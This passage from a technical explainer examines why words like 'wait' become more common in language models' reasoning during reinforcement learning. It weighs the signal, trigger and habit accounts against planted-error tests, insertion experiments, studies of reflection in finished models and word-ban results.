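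A prompt that stays the same throughout training can explain why markers are present at the start, but not directly why they increase. It could contribute to the increase if reinforcement learning makes the model better at following instructions. When the prompt asks for "Wait", a base model might leave the word out of most responses and a trained model might include it, even though the reward doesn't depend on the word. Testing both models with the short prompt would help separate this effect from a habit that no longer depends on the request.

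This uncertainty may affect Chen and colleagues' evidence that base models already reflect. They tracked reflection keywords while training STILL-3-Zero-32B without a word bonus, and report a keyword ratio of about 0.1 before the first training step. But their recommended settings include the detailed prompt, and if they used it for this run, it could account for some of those keywords. The keyword list also includes "correct", which is common in mathematical writing even when the writer isn't checking anything.

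## Do the markers spread because they help the model reach correct answers?

The markers may spread partly because they help the model reach correct answers, but the evidence is mixed. In OLMo-3, "wait" became a better sign of an error as it became more common, which supports this explanation. In finished models, however, most reflection leaves the answer unchanged, and banning the words often lowers accuracy only slightly. None of this evidence directly measures how much the words helped during training, when they spread.

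### How an outcome reward could favour a useful word

The earlier calculation for competing styles of solution also applies to a single word. Suppose that, at some point in a solution, the final answer is correct with probability $a$ if the model writes "wait" and $b$ if it writes something else. The average push on the word is again proportional to $a-b$, so training favors "wait" if it improves the model's chances from that point on, even if those chances are poor. Suppose that after a faulty step the model succeeds 20% of the time with "wait" and 10% without it, while attempts with no faulty step succeed 80% of the time. Responses containing "wait" will then be much less accurate than the rest. Training will still make the word more common after faulty steps, because failed attempts that didn't use it at that point make the alternatives less likely.

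Low accuracy among responses with markers is therefore not enough to refute the idea that markers spread because they help. Testing that idea requires comparing the model's accuracy when it writes the word with its accuracy when it doesn't write it at the same point.

### Signal, trigger or habit

A marker could spread alongside correct answers in three ways, which Kou and colleagues distinguish by what they predict:

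| Account | After planted errors | If someone inserts "wait" after a correct step | If someone bans "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal: the model writes the word when it has noticed an error | the word separates errors from correct steps better | little changes | little is lost if the model can correct itself in other words |
| Trigger: the word starts a check, whether or not there is an error | the word also spreads after correct steps, without separating the two better | the model rechecks more | accuracy falls, unless other words start the same checks |
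| Habit: imprecise credit carried the word along | the word's link to errors does not improve | nothing changes | nothing is lost |

Checking is useful under both the signal and trigger accounts, but the word itself helps only under the trigger account. If the word is a signal, the model earns the reward by noticing the error, and "wait" spreads because it introduces the correction.

Kou and colleagues compare the habit account to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work on "superstition" in pigeons, which repeated whatever they happened to be doing when food arrived. They predict that such habits will be rarer when GRPO compares more responses per question, because chance then has less influence on the advantages. They planned to test this by varying the number of responses but did not run the experiment.

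Chance alone is a poor explanation for a large, sustained rise. A word that doesn't affect whether the model answers correctly has $a = b$, so its average push is zero, and luck should make it rarer about as often as more common. The word could spread more steadily if it belongs to a style of writing that succeeds for other reasons.

### Planted errors in OLMo-3

To test what "wait" signals, Kou and colleagues took a series of correct steps for each problem and made a copy with one arithmetic error. Checkpoints from the OLMo-3 RL-Zero run continued both versions, and a program recorded whether a marker appeared within two sentences. The hit rate is the percentage of versions with an error where a marker appeared, and the false-alarm rate is the percentage of error-free versions where one appeared.

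A smoke detector that goes off more often during fires is not necessarily a better detector, since it may also go off more often when someone makes toast. Sensitivity, written $d'$, takes both rates into account:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of zero means that the word is equally common after errors and correct steps. For "wait" alone, the results were:

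| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after a planted error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after error-free steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity | 0.77 | 1.29 |

The model used "wait" more freely, but it also became better at using it in the right place. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.77 while the hit rate rose to 73.7%, the false-alarm rate would have reached about 45%. The result contradicted Kou and colleagues' prediction that "wait" would lose its connection to errors.

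This fits the signal account best. The model also became much better at mathematics during the run, so it may have detected more errors and flagged them in the same way as before. The test covers only planted arithmetic errors and doesn't show whether the model then corrected them.

Better error detection does not explain the whole rise either. The share of continuations containing "wait" grew about 1.6-fold after errors and 1.3-fold after correct steps, while the word's rate in ordinary responses grew 2.5-fold. Repetitions such as "Wait, wait" may account for some of the difference, because the test records only whether the word appears, not how often.

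Many uses of the word probably don't follow an error. If one step in ten were wrong, the rates in the table would imply that about three quarters of the trained model's uses followed correct steps. One response from the end of training contains "Wait, 2 is 2/1," which corrects nothing. The word's faster growth on easy problems also suggests this.

### Inserting "wait" after a correct step

To find out whether the word causes rechecking, Kou and colleagues ran the same insertion test on OLMo-3 as on Qwen2.5-32B. They inserted several openers after 300 correct steps and had the model continue each one four times. A language model that couldn't see the openers judged whether the next three sentences revised the step:

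| Inserted words | Revisions, base model | Revisions, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| "Next," | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| "Hmm," | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| "Wait," | 11.7% | 20.8% |
| "Hold on," | 13.3% | 21.3% |

These figures appear to support the trigger account, since "Wait," prompted revisions even in the base model and its effect grew during training. But "Hold on," worked just as well, so the effect wouldn't explain why training favoured "wait" in particular.

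The judge's weak agreement with human annotators undermines these conclusions. It caught only 26.8% of the revisions they identified, though it correctly labeled 93.9% of the other cases as not revisions. Adjusting for these error rates would raise the 20.8% for "Wait," to 71% but make the 5.5% for "Next," negative. The measure based on changed values was also unreliable. Kou and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive.

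Even a reliable result would not have shown that "wait" helps. Every step before the insertion was correct, which left no error to fix, and the experiment measured whether the model revised its work rather than whether its final answer was correct.

### Reflection that changes nothing

Liu and colleagues made a more direct comparison using R1-Zero's own answers. They selected MATH questions on which the model had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

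Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of differences in question difficulty, but the result is still ambiguous. "No more accurate" includes ties, and R1-Zero must tie on any question it always gets right. Counting questions also doesn't show whether the gains on some were larger than the losses on others. Liu and colleagues leave open the possibility that reflection helped the model explore during training, which a test of the finished model can't detect.

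In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied the text that reasoning models write after first reaching a possible answer, which they counted as reflection. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every point where a response reached a possible answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks.

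More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Even a small gain in accuracy can be enough to make reflection spread. An outcome reward doesn't penalize extra tokens unless a response reaches the length limit, so a check that corrects one answer in fifty and spoils fewer than that still raises the average reward. Kang and colleagues also found a gain from reflection. When they stopped Qwen3-8B at what a small detector classified as its first answer, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

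A comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning is a stronger objection to the idea that the markers spread because they help. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. If training had mainly taught these models to correct wrong answers, the gain from reflection should have grown more.

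However, this method counts everything before the first answer as part of the first try. If a model writes "wait" halfway through a derivation and fixes a sign error, its first answer improves, but Kang and colleagues' figures would not count that as a benefit of reflection. Both models had also learned from reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, so the results offer little evidence about how reflection spreads in a zero-RL run.

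### Reflection in failing attempts

In other experiments, responses that switched strategy partway through were less accurate than those that didn't. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO and sampled their responses throughout training. The tasks were mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle. GPT-4o labelled a response as switching strategy only if it also contained a verbal cue such as "wait".

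Only 6.31% of responses contained such a shift, and shifts did not become more common with training. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 2.57% of responses with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44% of the rest.

Most of that gap comes from combining the tasks. The model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, and the reported rates imply that those puzzles accounted for over 80% of all the shifts. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% for responses with a shift and 32.7% for those without. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared responses to the same problem, the difference in accuracy shrank from 18 points to about 8.

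The remaining penalty doesn't show that shifting did harm. A model is more likely to abandon an approach that is failing, so even on the same problem, attempts with a shift may have been going worse before it. These runs are also limited evidence about why the markers spread, because shifts were rare and did not become more common. The definition of a shift excludes a "wait" that introduces a routine check, and by this definition even DeepSeek-R1 shifted strategy in no more than about 5% of its responses.

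Reflection can do harm. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, describes "Oops Moments" during zero-RL training of Qwen2.5-32B, in which the model finds the right answer, then reconsiders and replaces it with a wrong one. In one response, it wrote "Wait, let me double check", added a condition that wasn't in the problem, and ended with a wrong answer. In another, it changed 11 to 17 after writing "However, re-examining the problem". Two examples can't show whether reflection spoils more answers than it rescues. If it does for this base model, an outcome reward would discourage reflection, which might help explain why other zero-RL models trained from it hardly ever write "wait".

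### Taking the words away

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned 17 words while finished models answered questions. The list included "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "verify". Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned 35 words in two smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. Some of their results were:

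| Study | Model | Test | Accuracy, words allowed | Accuracy, words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Kimi-VL (images and text) | EMMA-mini | 34.8% | 27.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | R1-distilled 7B | AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | R1-distilled 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
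| Yu and colleagues | R1-distilled 7B | GSM8K | 91.2% | 89.5% |

The large text models lost little or no accuracy, and their responses became 13% to 31% shorter on the mathematics tests. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so a difference of 2 points is less than one problem. The losses for the smallest model and for Kimi-VL are harder to attribute to chance.

As with the penalties on markers, a benefit from shorter responses could hide the harm from skipping checks. Yu and colleagues allowed only 4,096 tokens, a tight limit for models that often write much more on contest problems.

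Their list also includes ordinary words such as "I", "we" and "let", so the ban changes much more than reflection. To control for this, they banned random words and words of similar frequency instead. These bans generally led to lower accuracy than banning the reflection markers. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.5% with the markers banned, 39.0% with random words banned and 38.7% with no words banned.

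The models still checked their work under both bans. Qwen3-32B detected and discarded a false root of an equation, and Yu and colleagues also found verification without the markers. These results count against the idea that a model needs "wait" to check its work. They are consistent with the signal account, in which the model detects an error and can express this in other words, but they are equally consistent with the markers being a mere habit.

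### Useful early, redundant later

A finished model may not need a word that helped it earlier in training. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are correct, $f$ the chance that a second look fixes a wrong answer, and $s$ the chance that it spoils a right one. The second look changes accuracy by

$$(1-p)f - ps$$

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's experiments provide figures for $f$ and $s$. As well as labelling spontaneous shifts, they asked the 1.5-billion-parameter model each mathematics question a second time, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider" and an instruction to think step by step. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt fixed 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, which makes $f$ and $s$ almost equal, at about 23% each.

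The second look helped because the model's first answers were wrong about twice as often as they were right. If $f$ and $s$ stayed the same, the benefit would vanish once the model got half its first answers right. At 80%, a second look would lower accuracy by about 14 points. A better model would presumably spoil fewer right answers, but it would also have fewer wrong ones to fix. The added instruction may also have contributed to the gain, and the comparison is with a first attempt rather than a second attempt without the cue.

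Reflection could therefore spread while a model is still often wrong and remain after reflection has stopped helping. Once writing "wait" makes no difference to the answer, $a - b$ is zero and an outcome reward no longer makes the word more or less frequent. Banning the word from the finished model would then not lower accuracy, even though it had spread because it was useful.

Researchers could test this using checkpoints saved during training. At points where a model is about as likely to write "wait" as something else, they could have it continue both ways and compare the final answers. If "wait" spread because it was useful, it should improve accuracy at the checkpoints where its use is growing, regardless of its effect at the end of training.

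R1-Zero doesn't easily fit the pattern of reflection being useful early in training, because its use of "wait" rose sharply only late in the run. Rechecking might still have helped at that stage if the remaining errors were on hard problems and the longer response limit gave the model enough space to fix them.
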